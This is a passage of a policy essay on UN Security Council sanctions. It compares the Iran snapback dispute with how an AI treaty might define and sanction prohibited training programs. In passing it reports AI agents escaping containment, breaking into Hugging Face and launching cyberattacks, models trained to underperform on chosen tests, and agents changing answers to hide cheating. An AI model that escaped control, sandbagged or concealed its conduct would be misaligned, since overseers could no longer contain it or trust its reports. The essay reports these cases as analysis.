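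The next attempt had a much better basis. Iran had kept to the deal's limits for about a year after the American withdrawal in 2018, then exceeded them in stages. By 2025 it held more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, well beyond what the deal allowed. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement over undeclared nuclear material and activities. The vote was 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions and China and Russia among those against. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, the United States joined on 21 June, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors.

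France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Council on 28 August. On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to continue sanctions relief. Daily Sabah's *UN Security Council keeps Iran sanctions, leaves room for delay* reported that Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria supported it, nine members voted against and two abstained. Britain justified its vote by citing more than 60 IAEA reports over six years, in the UK government's *Iran’s nuclear escalation is a threat to international peace and security*. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month extension, which failed by the same margin, according to Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025). The old sanctions returned on 27 September.

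Both drafts would have failed even if no state had a veto, because each got only four of the nine votes it needed. Most of the Council wanted the sanctions back, or at least did not want to vote for relief.

### The case that snapback never happened

After the second vote, Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyansky, told the Council that "there has been no snapback and there will be no ..." (RFE/RL, 2025). Russia and China have given two reasons for this position.

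One argument against snapback is that the European states had lost the right to start it. At a Council meeting in March 2026, Russia's representative said the Europeans had forfeited this right through "chronic violations" of the deal, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*. This argument has some merit. In October 2023 the Europeans kept sanctions that the deal had scheduled for removal, and the International Court of Justice wrote in its 1971 opinion on Namibia that a party which does not fulfil its own obligations cannot keep the rights that go with them.

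The European position still seems stronger. Resolution 2231 let any participant trigger snapback, whether or not it had kept its own commitments, and the three European states never left the deal. By October 2023 Iran had also been exceeding its limits for four years. Snapback was meant to keep Russia and China from blocking sanctions, and it could not have done that if a friend of the accused state could cancel it by disputing the accuser's conduct.

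The other reason is that resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, which removed the Iranian nuclear issue from the Council's agenda. But under the same resolution, this would not happen if the old sanctions had already returned. So the expiry argument holds only if snapback was invalid. No court has ruled on that, and a majority of the Council cannot make Russia and China accept its reading.

### A committee with no chair

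The March 2026 meeting took place shortly after the United States and Israel began new strikes on Iran on 28 February. The United States held the Council's presidency that month. Russia and China objected to holding the meeting, but the question was procedural, so they could not veto it, and they lost the vote 11 to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining.

They had more success in the committee that supervises the Iran sanctions. Snapback had revived the committee, but it decides by consensus and needs a chair. Council members allocate the chairs of all the Council's subsidiary bodies as a single package, so the disagreement over Iran delayed the other appointments too. Pakistan's representative proposed treating the Iran committee separately. In August the North Korea committee had no chair for the year either.

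In April the UN's staff proposed eight experts to rebuild the Iran panel, and China and Russia rejected all of them, according to diplomats quoted by The National. When the Council met on 10 September, the committee still formally existed but was largely inactive, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026).

The day before, the IAEA Board had voted to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time since 2006. The Board had found Iran in non-compliance again in June 2026, because Iran had refused inspectors access to the bombed sites and given no updated account of its nuclear material. According to the Arms Control Association, the vote to report was 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions, and Russia, China and Niger voted against. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, replied that American and Israeli strikes had made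 safe access "materially impossible". Iran, China and Russia jointly said that the report had no legal basis.

On 17 September Russia and China vetoed an American draft to renew the expert panel's mandate for a year. Eleven Council members voted in favour and two abstained. Russia's delegation said the Council had already finished with the Iranian nuclear issue, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

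The two times the Board has reported Iran make a useful comparison.

| | 2006 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's treaty status | NPT party | NPT party |
| IAEA Board's vote to report Iran | 27–3, with 5 abstentions | 23–3, with 8 abstentions |
| China and Russia on the Board | In favour | Against |
| Inspectors' access | Limited but continuing | None to the bombed sites |
| Council's response by the end of September | Binding order to suspend enrichment | Veto of the expert panel |

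The Board's majority was not much smaller in 2026, and Iran's stock of enriched uranium was far more dangerous. The biggest difference was how two permanent members voted.

The 2015 negotiators had protected the sanctions from a veto, but not the means of supervising them. The old resolutions could be restored without a new decision, but choosing a chair, approving experts and renewing a panel each required one, which Russia and China could block. A better procedure might have let the Secretary-General appoint the experts automatically and kept them in office as long as the sanctions lasted, but it still would not have made Russia stop trading with Iran.

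### Whether the sanctions still bind

Britain maintains that the vetoes did not change the sanctions themselves. Ambassador Sarah MacIntosh told the General Assembly on 1 October that the sanctions remained "fully in force" and bound every member state, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate*. She conceded that the panel would cease to operate and that the committee's work would be harder.

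If snapback was valid, she is right. A veto blocks a new decision without repealing earlier ones, and states' duty to carry out the restored resolutions never depended on having a panel to monitor them. The UN's summary of the March meeting treats the sanctions as restored. But the most important trading partners of Iran's armed forces do not accept that they have this duty. The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that, at the same Assembly meeting, the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, alleged that Russia had transferred fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles to Iran in late 2025.

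Waltz also announced plans for an independent panel on Iran, much like the one on North Korea. He did not explain how it would work, according to JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*. It would probably be harder to start than the North Korea panel, since Russia and China accept that the North Korea sanctions exist and dispute only how to apply them.

### Iran's debate about leaving the treaty

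The treaty baseline may not last. On 20 September 2026 Iranian lawmakers were pushing a bill to leave the NPT, according to *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) from Press TV, the state broadcaster. By late October parliament had registered ten such proposals, according to UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*, which cites Al Jazeera. Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026) reports that a senior member of parliament questioned the treaty's relevance after the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites.

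Parliament does not seem to have the final word. TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* reported that Ebrahim Azizi, the chairman of its national security committee, said on 23 November that parliament would act quickly once the state had made a decision. Vestnik Kavkaza's *Иран готов выйти из ДНЯО, заявили в парламенте* reported that the foreign ministry's spokesman said there was no such decision and that Iran was meeting its obligations while it remained a party. The IAEA Board disagrees that Iran is meeting its obligations. Iranian officials had also threatened to leave the treaty before snapback and then did not, so the bills may be mostly a way to put pressure on the United States during negotiations.

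Iran would have a better case for withdrawal than North Korea had. The bombing of nuclear facilities by a nuclear-weapon state fits the "extraordinary events" of Article X much more closely than the military exercises North Korea cited. If snapback was valid, though, the order in resolution 1737 to suspend enrichment would still bind Iran after it withdrew, just as resolution 1718 binds North Korea. China and Russia reject that order, so in their view very little international law would then restrain Iran's enrichment.

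### What else might explain the split

The American withdrawal from the 2015 deal probably did most to divide the Council over Iran. All five permanent members had endorsed the deal, and the United States left while inspectors were still finding Iran in compliance. China and Russia have cited this grievance ever since. In June 2020 they voted against an IAEA Board resolution that only asked Iran to let inspectors into two sites. The withdrawal also led to much of the enrichment that the Europeans later complained about. It does not explain the vetoes over North Korea, though China has a similar complaint there, that the United States failed to reciprocate in 2018.

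The attacks of 2025 and 2026 worsened a split that already existed, since China and Russia had opposed the Board's finding the day before the first bombs fell. China's representative pointed out in March that the United States had gone to war before its latest talks with Iran were over. The attacks also damaged the inspection system. Iran's refusal to admit inspectors is a breach, but it is easier to defend when the sites are in ruins and might be bombed again.

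Russia's war in Ukraine is the best explanation for the 2024 veto, since Russia was buying weapons from North Korea. In the Associated Press report *Russian veto effectively ends the UN panel that monitors North Korea nuclear*, Lederer also links Russia's change of position to its growing hostility towards the West since the war began. The war does less to explain why China joined the vetoes of 2022 and 2026. China and Russia had also first circulated a draft to ease the North Korea sanctions in December 2019, more than two years before the full-scale invasion.

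All three explanations concern how the permanent members behaved towards each other or towards Iran, and none involves a change in what the NPT forbids. That supports the view that a treaty cannot replace agreement among the permanent members. The comparison between 2006 and 2026 is imperfect, however, because inspectors could see much less in 2026. It also does not show that Russia and China alone caused the breakdown, since the United States left the deal and bombed Iran, whose nuclear program the Council was supposed to be handling.

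### What the treaty can do without their agreement

Iran's case still reached the Council through the treaty. Because Iran had to account for its uranium, the IAEA could report that it had lost track of it, and 23 states on the Board could call this a breach without relying on American or Israeli intelligence. But each of these steps needs some cooperation from the accused state, and a finding based on what inspectors were not allowed to see is less persuasive than the swab samples and missing gas were in 2003.

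Sanctions can also outlast the agreement that produced them. Those on North Korea remain law because Russia and China cannot repeal them without American, British and French consent. But the split has frozen them roughly as they stood in 2017. The Council has added no measures to counter new methods of evasion, and anything that needs regular renewal can lapse. Earlier agreement helps only where the permanent members once agreed to impose sanctions. The Council has never imposed any on Syria over its undeclared reactor, so there were none to preserve when China and Russia sided with Syria in 2011.

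The old resolutions and the treaty behind them also give willing states something to enforce together. The eleven states that monitor North Korea can say they are checking compliance with decisions Russia itself voted for, which is a stronger position than that of a group of American allies enforcing its own rules. They can publish evidence and apply their own sanctions, but they can't stop a train from crossing the border between North Korea and Russia.

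This suggests that the second condition matters more than the first for the argument about AI. The Council has imposed sanctions without a clear treaty breach when its permanent members agreed, and has failed to sanction a state that broke a treaty because they were split. An AI treaty with inspectors would probably produce findings and majorities like those the Board produced in September 2026, but the Council would be no more successful in acting on them unless its permanent members also agreed on what to do next.

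## Why no agreed law defines a prohibited AI program

AI has no treaty baseline, meaning no widely accepted rule on which programs are prohibited. By late November 2026, governments had produced one treaty on AI, a large European law, several UN General Assembly resolutions and many declarations. Some restrict particular uses of AI, but none prohibits a state from building a more powerful system.

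### The rules that exist

The treaty is the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, which the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened for signature in September 2024. Its parties promise to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. However, Article 3 excludes most of what a sanctions resolution would cover. It leaves out national defence and lets parties exempt work that protects their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train the world's most capable model without coming under the convention.

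Article 16(4) comes closest to a prohibition. It requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that the party considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that makes the assessment and decides against a ban has complied. Each party also appoints its own overseers and reports on its activities to a conference of the parties. The conference can make recommendations but has no inspectors.

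According to the Council of Europe, the convention takes effect three months after five signatories, including three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The United States and Britain signed it the day it opened for signature. Canada, Israel and Japan have also signed, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). China took no part in negotiating it.

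The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is much stricter, but it is the law of 27 states. Article 5 bans a short list of practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. For general-purpose models the Act imposes duties instead of bans. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations that computer chips perform. The developer may continue training such a model but must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The Commission can impose fines and, as a last resort, order a model off the European market. The Act exempts military and national security uses.

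The General Assembly has the broadest membership but the weakest powers. In March 2024 it adopted by consensus an American-drafted resolution that calls on states to stop using AI systems they cannot operate in line with human rights law. The resolution covers only civilian AI and is not binding. In August 2025 the Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments meet, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's 40 members published a preliminary report in July 2026 whose warnings included "challenges associated with controlling the technology", according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*. A brief on the loss of human control followed in September, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The panel can advise governments on the evidence,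 but it has no right to enter data centres.

Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with little or no human involvement, have gone on the longest. In Goldberg's interview *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation traces them to a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In November 2026 about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, and the conference agreed only to keep working until 2028, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The outcome may not be binding even then. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the failure to open formal negotiations to Russia. If the talks produce a treaty, it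 will restrict a class of weapons but not the training of general-purpose models.

### What Guterres asked for

On 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common methods of evaluating and verifying its risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

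Guterres used "baselines" to mean minimum safety standards, not a treaty baseline. His framework would include coordinated testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of frontier models, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*. The framework contains no prohibition, and he said the aim was "not to stop innovation", as quoted in dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Independent evaluation could eventually matter for sanctions, because it would give the Council a source other than one government's accusation. But Guterres was asking for talks to begin, and he was due to leave office five weeks later.

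In September the leaders of Finland and Norway had gone a little further in their Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. They asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". They did not specify the thresholds, and requiring states to meet is a much weaker measure than requiring them to stop AI development. The endorsers named in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) include Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, but no permanent member of the Security Council.

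These texts stay vague partly because governments disagree about what they fear. Goldberg describes sharply different perceptions of the risks in developed and developing countries. Many of the governments at Bridgetown wanted access to computing power at least as much as protection from it, and the summit's final call urged more investment in AI in the Global South. A government with hardly any AI industry has little reason to sign a ban that might prevent it from building one.

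### How the nuclear inspectors draw a line

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines neither a nuclear weapon nor the point at which a state has begun to "manufacture" one. The IAEA filled part of the gap with a technical measure, the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material with which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

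The figures are open to dispute. In 1995 two analysts at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that a competent designer needed far less and that the plutonium figure should be 1 kilogram. Inspectors use the significant quantity to decide how closely to check a site. It is not a legal limit, and a state must account for all its declared material. The gas missing in Iran in 2003 weighed 1.9 kilograms, far below the significant quantity of 10 tonnes for natural uranium, but Iran was still in breach because it had hidden the material and how it was used.

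A rule on AI could therefore work with an imprecise threshold if it also required declarations. But plutonium's danger also hardly changes over time, and a rule on AI would be harder to make work without that stability. Eight kilograms of plutonium was enough for a bomb in 1970 and is enough now, and no new technique will make a few grams enough.

### Four ways to define a prohibited program

An AI treaty could define a prohibited program by the calculations used in training, what the finished system can do, what someone does with it, or what the developer is trying to achieve.

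| Basis | Example of a line | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Count the chips and monitor their use |
| Measured capability | No model that enables a novice to make a known biological weapon | Test the model |
| Conduct or use | No AI agent that breaks into another country's banks | Investigate incidents |
| Intent | No program that aims at superintelligence | Documents, interviews, whistleblowers |

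#### Training compute

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also prohibits runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. It sets a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model, because otherwise a developer could start from a powerful public model and stay within the rules.

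These limits are strict. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times MIRI's threshold for a ban. The European Union's threshold for extra duties is ten times MIRI's.

No instrument can measure how many operations (FLOP) were used to train a finished model, so both drafts rely on controlling the hardware. Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a declared and monitored facility. The treaty draft rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations a second. Sixteen of them running at half that speed would reach the approval threshold of 10²² operations in about two weeks, but would need four years to reach the ban's threshold of 10²⁴. Someone with 16 chips could therefore break the approval rule undetected, but would have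 great difficulty breaking the ban.

A FLOP, unlike a kilogram of plutonium, becomes more useful every year as researchers improve their methods. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that continued for two years, a training run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit could match one that takes 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP today, or twice what DeepSeek-R1 took. Scher and colleagues concede that models at their limit will become more capable, perhaps much more, so they also propose restricting research into better algorithms. If that worked, the threshold would last longer, but inspectors can count chips far more reliably than they can track research.

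Governments could also lower the threshold over time. In the If Anyone Builds It draft, the head of a new international agency could change it at once in an emergency, and a majority of the agency's 15-member council would have to confirm the change within thirty days. States have accepted something similar in the Montreal Protocol, whose parties can tighten limits on ozone-depleting chemicals by a vote that binds even those who voted against. However, those limits apply to refrigerants and similar chemicals, and a government might hesitate to let other governments decide each year how much computing its industry may use.

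#### Measured capability

In principle, it would make more sense to regulate what a system can do, since the danger comes from its capabilities. OpenAI does this in its own safety rules. Under the April 2025 version, a model reaches the "high" level in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help towards making a known biological threat. A company or an inspector could test for this by giving one group of volunteers the model and another group only ordinary tools, then comparing the plans they produce.

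The results of such tests depend on who runs them and how. A model may fail a task until someone gives it better software tools or a few more hours, so a failure shows only that the testers did not find the ability. A developer can also cheat by training a model to do badly on chosen tests while keeping its other skills, as researchers have already done with language models. The most serious problem for a ban is that nobody can test a model until it exists.

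The If Anyone Builds It draft is the extreme case. It defines superintelligence as an AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This describes the fear behind the treaty clearly enough, but an inspector could hardly test for it, which is presumably why the rest of the draft is about chips and FLOP.

#### Conduct or use

Rules about conduct are easier to state, and governments are used to writing them. When an interviewer in Bridgetown asked Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, what should happen if an AI agent hacked a Barbadian bank, she said the laboratory behind the model should answer for it, according to UA.News. Investigators could verify a breach of such a rule by tracing the intrusion, using the developer's logs if the developer handed them over.

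A conduct rule, though, would apply too late for sanctions against a program, because the bank would already have lost its money. It would also prohibit only the attack, not the work that made it possible. A general-purpose model that breaks into one bank may also be helping many other banks with their accounts. If a state orders such an attack, the rules against interfering in other states may already cover it, so the new prohibition might not add much.

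#### Intent

Intent matters in existing weapons law. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 prohibits toxic chemicals unless they are intended for permitted purposes, such as industry or medicine, and their types and quantities fit those purposes. An AI treaty could likewise forbid any program that aims at superintelligence. Some developers would be easy to identify because many AI companies, as Scher and colleagues point out, openly say they want to build AI that surpasses people at all cognitive tasks.

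Companies that say they are pursuing superintelligence would probably stop saying so if it became illegal. Their aims could then be hard to infer from their work, because a company that wants superintelligence and one that wants a better programming assistant may carry out much the same training run. The IAEA had similar difficulty with Iran, and did not reach a conclusion about its past weapons work until 2015.

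The If Anyone Builds It draft presumes intent instead of requiring proof of it. Under Article II, anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Inspectors therefore do not have to establish what a developer intended, but the intent rule becomes the same test as the compute rule, with a more serious name for the offence.

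Training compute seems the best of the four for a first treaty because it is the only one an inspector could check before the dangerous system existed. Governments would still need capability tests to learn when the compute threshold had become outdated.

### Resolution 1737 for an AI program

Suppose a state with no veto and no patron has 20,000 H100-type chips and starts a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, thirty times MIRI's limit. All five permanent members of the Security Council want to act. The table lists the six parts of resolution 1737 on Iran and what the Council could write in each for this case.

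| Slot | What the Council could write | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | The program is a threat to the peace | A broken rule, and an agency's report on the facts |
| Demand | Halt training above 10²⁴ FLOP; admit inspectors | An agreed limit, and the inspectors |
| Prohibited items | AI chips, the machines that make them, rented computing | A list that exporters have agreed among themselves |
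| Designated persons and entities | The developer, the data centre's operator, their managers | Little, if intelligence agencies know the names |
| Committee | All 15 Council members | Nothing |
| Exit condition | Suspend sanctions while training stops; end them on full compliance | A meaning for "compliance", and someone to confirm it |

The Security Council could legally declare a state's AI program a threat to the peace, since Article 39 of the UN Charter does not require the state to have broken any law. But when the Council acted against Iran in 2006, its members had three years of IAEA reports as evidence. States have not had to declare their AI chips to anyone, so there would be no false declarations to find. Members would have to rely on satellite pictures of a data centre, chip sales records and whatever American or Chinese intelligence agencies chose to share. Many governments would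 want stronger evidence, because much of what the United States told the Council about Iraq's weapons in February 2003 proved false.

The list of prohibited items would be easier to draw up. American export rules already define restricted chips by a measure of processing power, and the If Anyone Builds It draft uses the same measure. But those are one country's rules, whereas the Council was able to take its list for Iran from an association of exporters that included Russia and China. The drafters would also have to ban renting out computing power over the internet, or the target state could keep training AI on chips in another country.

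The exit condition is the hardest to specify. When Iran suspended enrichment, inspectors could seal the centrifuges and weigh the uranium. If the state in this example stopped training after a month, it would still have a partly trained model, a computer file that it could copy and hide. No inspector could prove that every copy was gone. The Council could ask for something easier to check, such as moving the chips to monitored sites. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to confirm what the chips were doing, until engineers developed tamper-resistant controls for them. The Council could create an inspection body, as it did for Iraq's weapons in 1991, but Iraq had just lost a war and was in a weak position to refuse.

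Sanctions would also have little time to work. At half their peak speed, 20,000 such chips would finish the run in about 35 days. Resolution 1737 gave states 60 days just to report what they had done to apply it, so an AI program could be complete before such reports were due. With Iran, the IAEA Board took more than three years to send the case to the Council, and Iran then needed years more to enrich a dangerous amount of uranium. Sanctions might still hinder the next run or keep the state from getting enough chips to serve many users, but to stop the first run they would probably have to be in place, or at least credible, before training began.

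### Is AI too general for the comparison?

Several of the critics in Hatz's review object to the nuclear analogy because AI is a general-purpose technology. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in 2018 that AI was less like a weapon than like electricity or the internal combustion engine, technologies for which no one would try to write a nonproliferation treaty. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more practical objection. They doubt that governments could enforce limits on who may build powerful AI as the knowledge spreads and the cost falls, and they would rather make society better able to withstand misuse.

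General usefulness evidently does not make a treaty impossible. The usual example is nuclear technology, which has peaceful uses too, yet governments still managed to write the NPT. The Chemical Weapons Convention likewise covers chemicals that factories also use to make pesticides and plastics.

This reply is correct but incomplete, because the two cases differ in degree. Bomb-grade uranium has very few civilian uses, so a state that gives it up loses almost nothing apart from the bomb. The largest AI training runs produce the same models that companies sell to the public. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up beneficial capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They think these sacrifices are justified because they consider the alternative so dangerous, but a government that does not share their fear will mostly see the losses.

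A narrow ban might be an easier place to start. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water in 1963, five years before the NPT opened for signature, and left underground tests for later. In 1995 governments banned blinding laser weapons before any army had made much use of them. For AI, an obvious candidate is a rule that only people may decide to use nuclear weapons, since few leaders want to hand over that decision. Guterres again urged the Council to support such a rule in his speech of 24 November.

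States can agree on the nuclear rule because it requires so little of them, but that also limits its value as a starting point. It would give the Council no grounds to complain about a training run. An early agreement might still be useful if it created an institution that could later take on harder work, as the IAEA did. Founded in 1957, it had more than a decade's experience before the NPT gave it a larger role. The If Anyone Builds It draft advises against small first steps, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand. Scher and colleagues include a plan for reaching their agreement in stages, which seems more realistic given their view that the political will for it does not yet exist.

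### Statements and red lines

In 1992 the Council issued a presidential statement on weapons of mass destruction. It might try to do without an AI treaty by issuing a similar statement about AI that escapes human control, which would make a later finding under Article 39 easier to defend. The Council issues these statements by consensus, so all fifteen members would have to agree, but a nonbinding statement is easier to agree on than sanctions.

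But the 1992 statement could rely on the NPT to define "proliferation", and no treaty similarly defines "dangerous AI". A Council statement could express alarm and still leave a government unable to tell whether its own program was covered. The Council could write a definition into a resolution binding on all states, modeled on resolution 1540, but its permanent members would then have to accept that definition for their own companies or explain why those companies should be exempt.

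Outside the Council, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and leading AI researchers, asked governments in September 2025 to agree on "red lines" by the end of 2026. These would be things AI must never do, such as control nuclear weapons, help build weapons of mass destruction, or copy itself without human approval. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, made a similar appeal to the Human Rights Council a year later. He also asked for independent verification, according to *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (Arete News, 2026). About five weeks before the campaign's deadline, governments had not reached an agreement.

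The campaign cannot serve as a baseline as it stands, because its signatories are mostly individuals and organisations with no power to bind a state. Its red lines also mix conduct and capability. "No copying itself" could mean that a model must not copy itself or that it must not be able to, and an inspector would need to know which. The Paris Call for AI Security has more official support, but its backers number only 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to President Macron, quoted by dpa-AFX, while the NPT has 191 parties.

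Campaigns sometimes turn into law quickly. A group of charities began campaigning against landmines in 1992, and governments signed a treaty banning them in 1997. About 160 states now belong to it, but the United States, China and Russia never joined. A red-lines treaty could easily end up with similar membership. That might be enough for sanctions against a small state, because the Council has held countries that never signed the NPT to its terms. But the treaty would also have to define its red lines and specify who would check compliance, and most of the people able to inspect a frontier AI laboratory work for companies in the countries most likely to stay out.

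## The leading AI developers are based in states with a veto

The United States and China are far ahead of every other country in developing frontier AI, and either could veto Security Council sanctions against its own companies. The other three permanent members have a veto but no leading developer. The five therefore have much less in common over AI than they had over nuclear weapons.

### Where companies build frontier AI

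Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* calls the United States and China "the two dominant players in AI development". The main American developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and the main Chinese developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese institutions and 3 from Europe.

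Computing capacity is even more concentrated. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) covers 500 large clusters of AI chips. The United States had about 75 per cent of their combined performance in early 2025, and China had 15 per cent. The data covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, and Chinese operators have reason to say little about chips that American rules bar them from buying. Companies have also added a lot of capacity since then, so these figures are a better guide to the ranking than to current shares.

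President Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States was leading China in AI "by a lot". Chinese models are nonetheless good enough for demanding work. In July, OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company had defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

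The United Kingdom is home to Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading laboratories, but an American company owns it. France has Mistral AI, which is independent but has far less computing power than the leading American developers. Russia's main developers, Yandex and Sberbank, are further behind, and Western sanctions restrict their access to advanced chips.

Several countries without a veto also have capable developers, including Canada, Israel, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The Emirates could become more important because American companies are helping to build a very large data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. But all four countries are close partners of the United States, which could veto sanctions against them. A state without such a partner would have trouble buying enough chips to compete. For now, the states that the Council could most easily sanction are therefore among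 the least likely to build frontier AI.

### The Council meeting of 23 September 2026

The Security Council had discussed AI every year since 2023. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (de Mooij, 2026) reports that the Council's meeting on 23 September 2026 was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. France held the Council's presidency that month, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting.

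Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent". He said that companies' AI agents had escaped containment, launched cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide cheating. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that Bengio called for governments to license frontier AI. He also rejected the companies' claim that competition forces them to hurry, saying they could slow down.

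Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most specific requests. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he wanted governments to outlaw AI-assisted work on biological weapons, test models by the same standards, improve how they verify what models can do, and report serious incidents internationally. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, and asked rival countries to cooperate as they had over earlier powerful technologies. Neither man's requests amounted to sanctions, and apart from the ban on biological weapons work, the requested measures would mostly produce information rather than limit AI development.

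France and Britain wanted common rules. France's Barrot said that AI's capabilities should not grow faster than people's ability to understand and control them, and he urged states to write rules within the UN, according to Xinhua's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). France also argued that the Security Council should discuss AI because the technology makes dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. That resembles the reasoning behind resolution 1540, which aims to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists.

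Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said that governments could not leave it to companies to prevent a disaster. He promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that he wanted a single set of global safety standards. The G20 has the advantage that no member holds a formal veto, but it cannot bind anyone.

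The United States rejected all of this. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that it "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control" over superintelligence, by which he meant frontier AI. He added that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He wanted each country's legislature to regulate AI, and he wanted international bodies to share good practice.

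Kratsios gave two main reasons. Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* reports the first, that elected representatives should make rules for their own people. This is reasonable for harms that stay within one country, but much weaker for an AI agent that crosses borders, because the people it harms abroad have no vote in American elections. His second reason was that governments cannot govern a technology they do not understand. This is a good reason to build expertise before writing detailed rules, but it does not explain why the rules should never be international.

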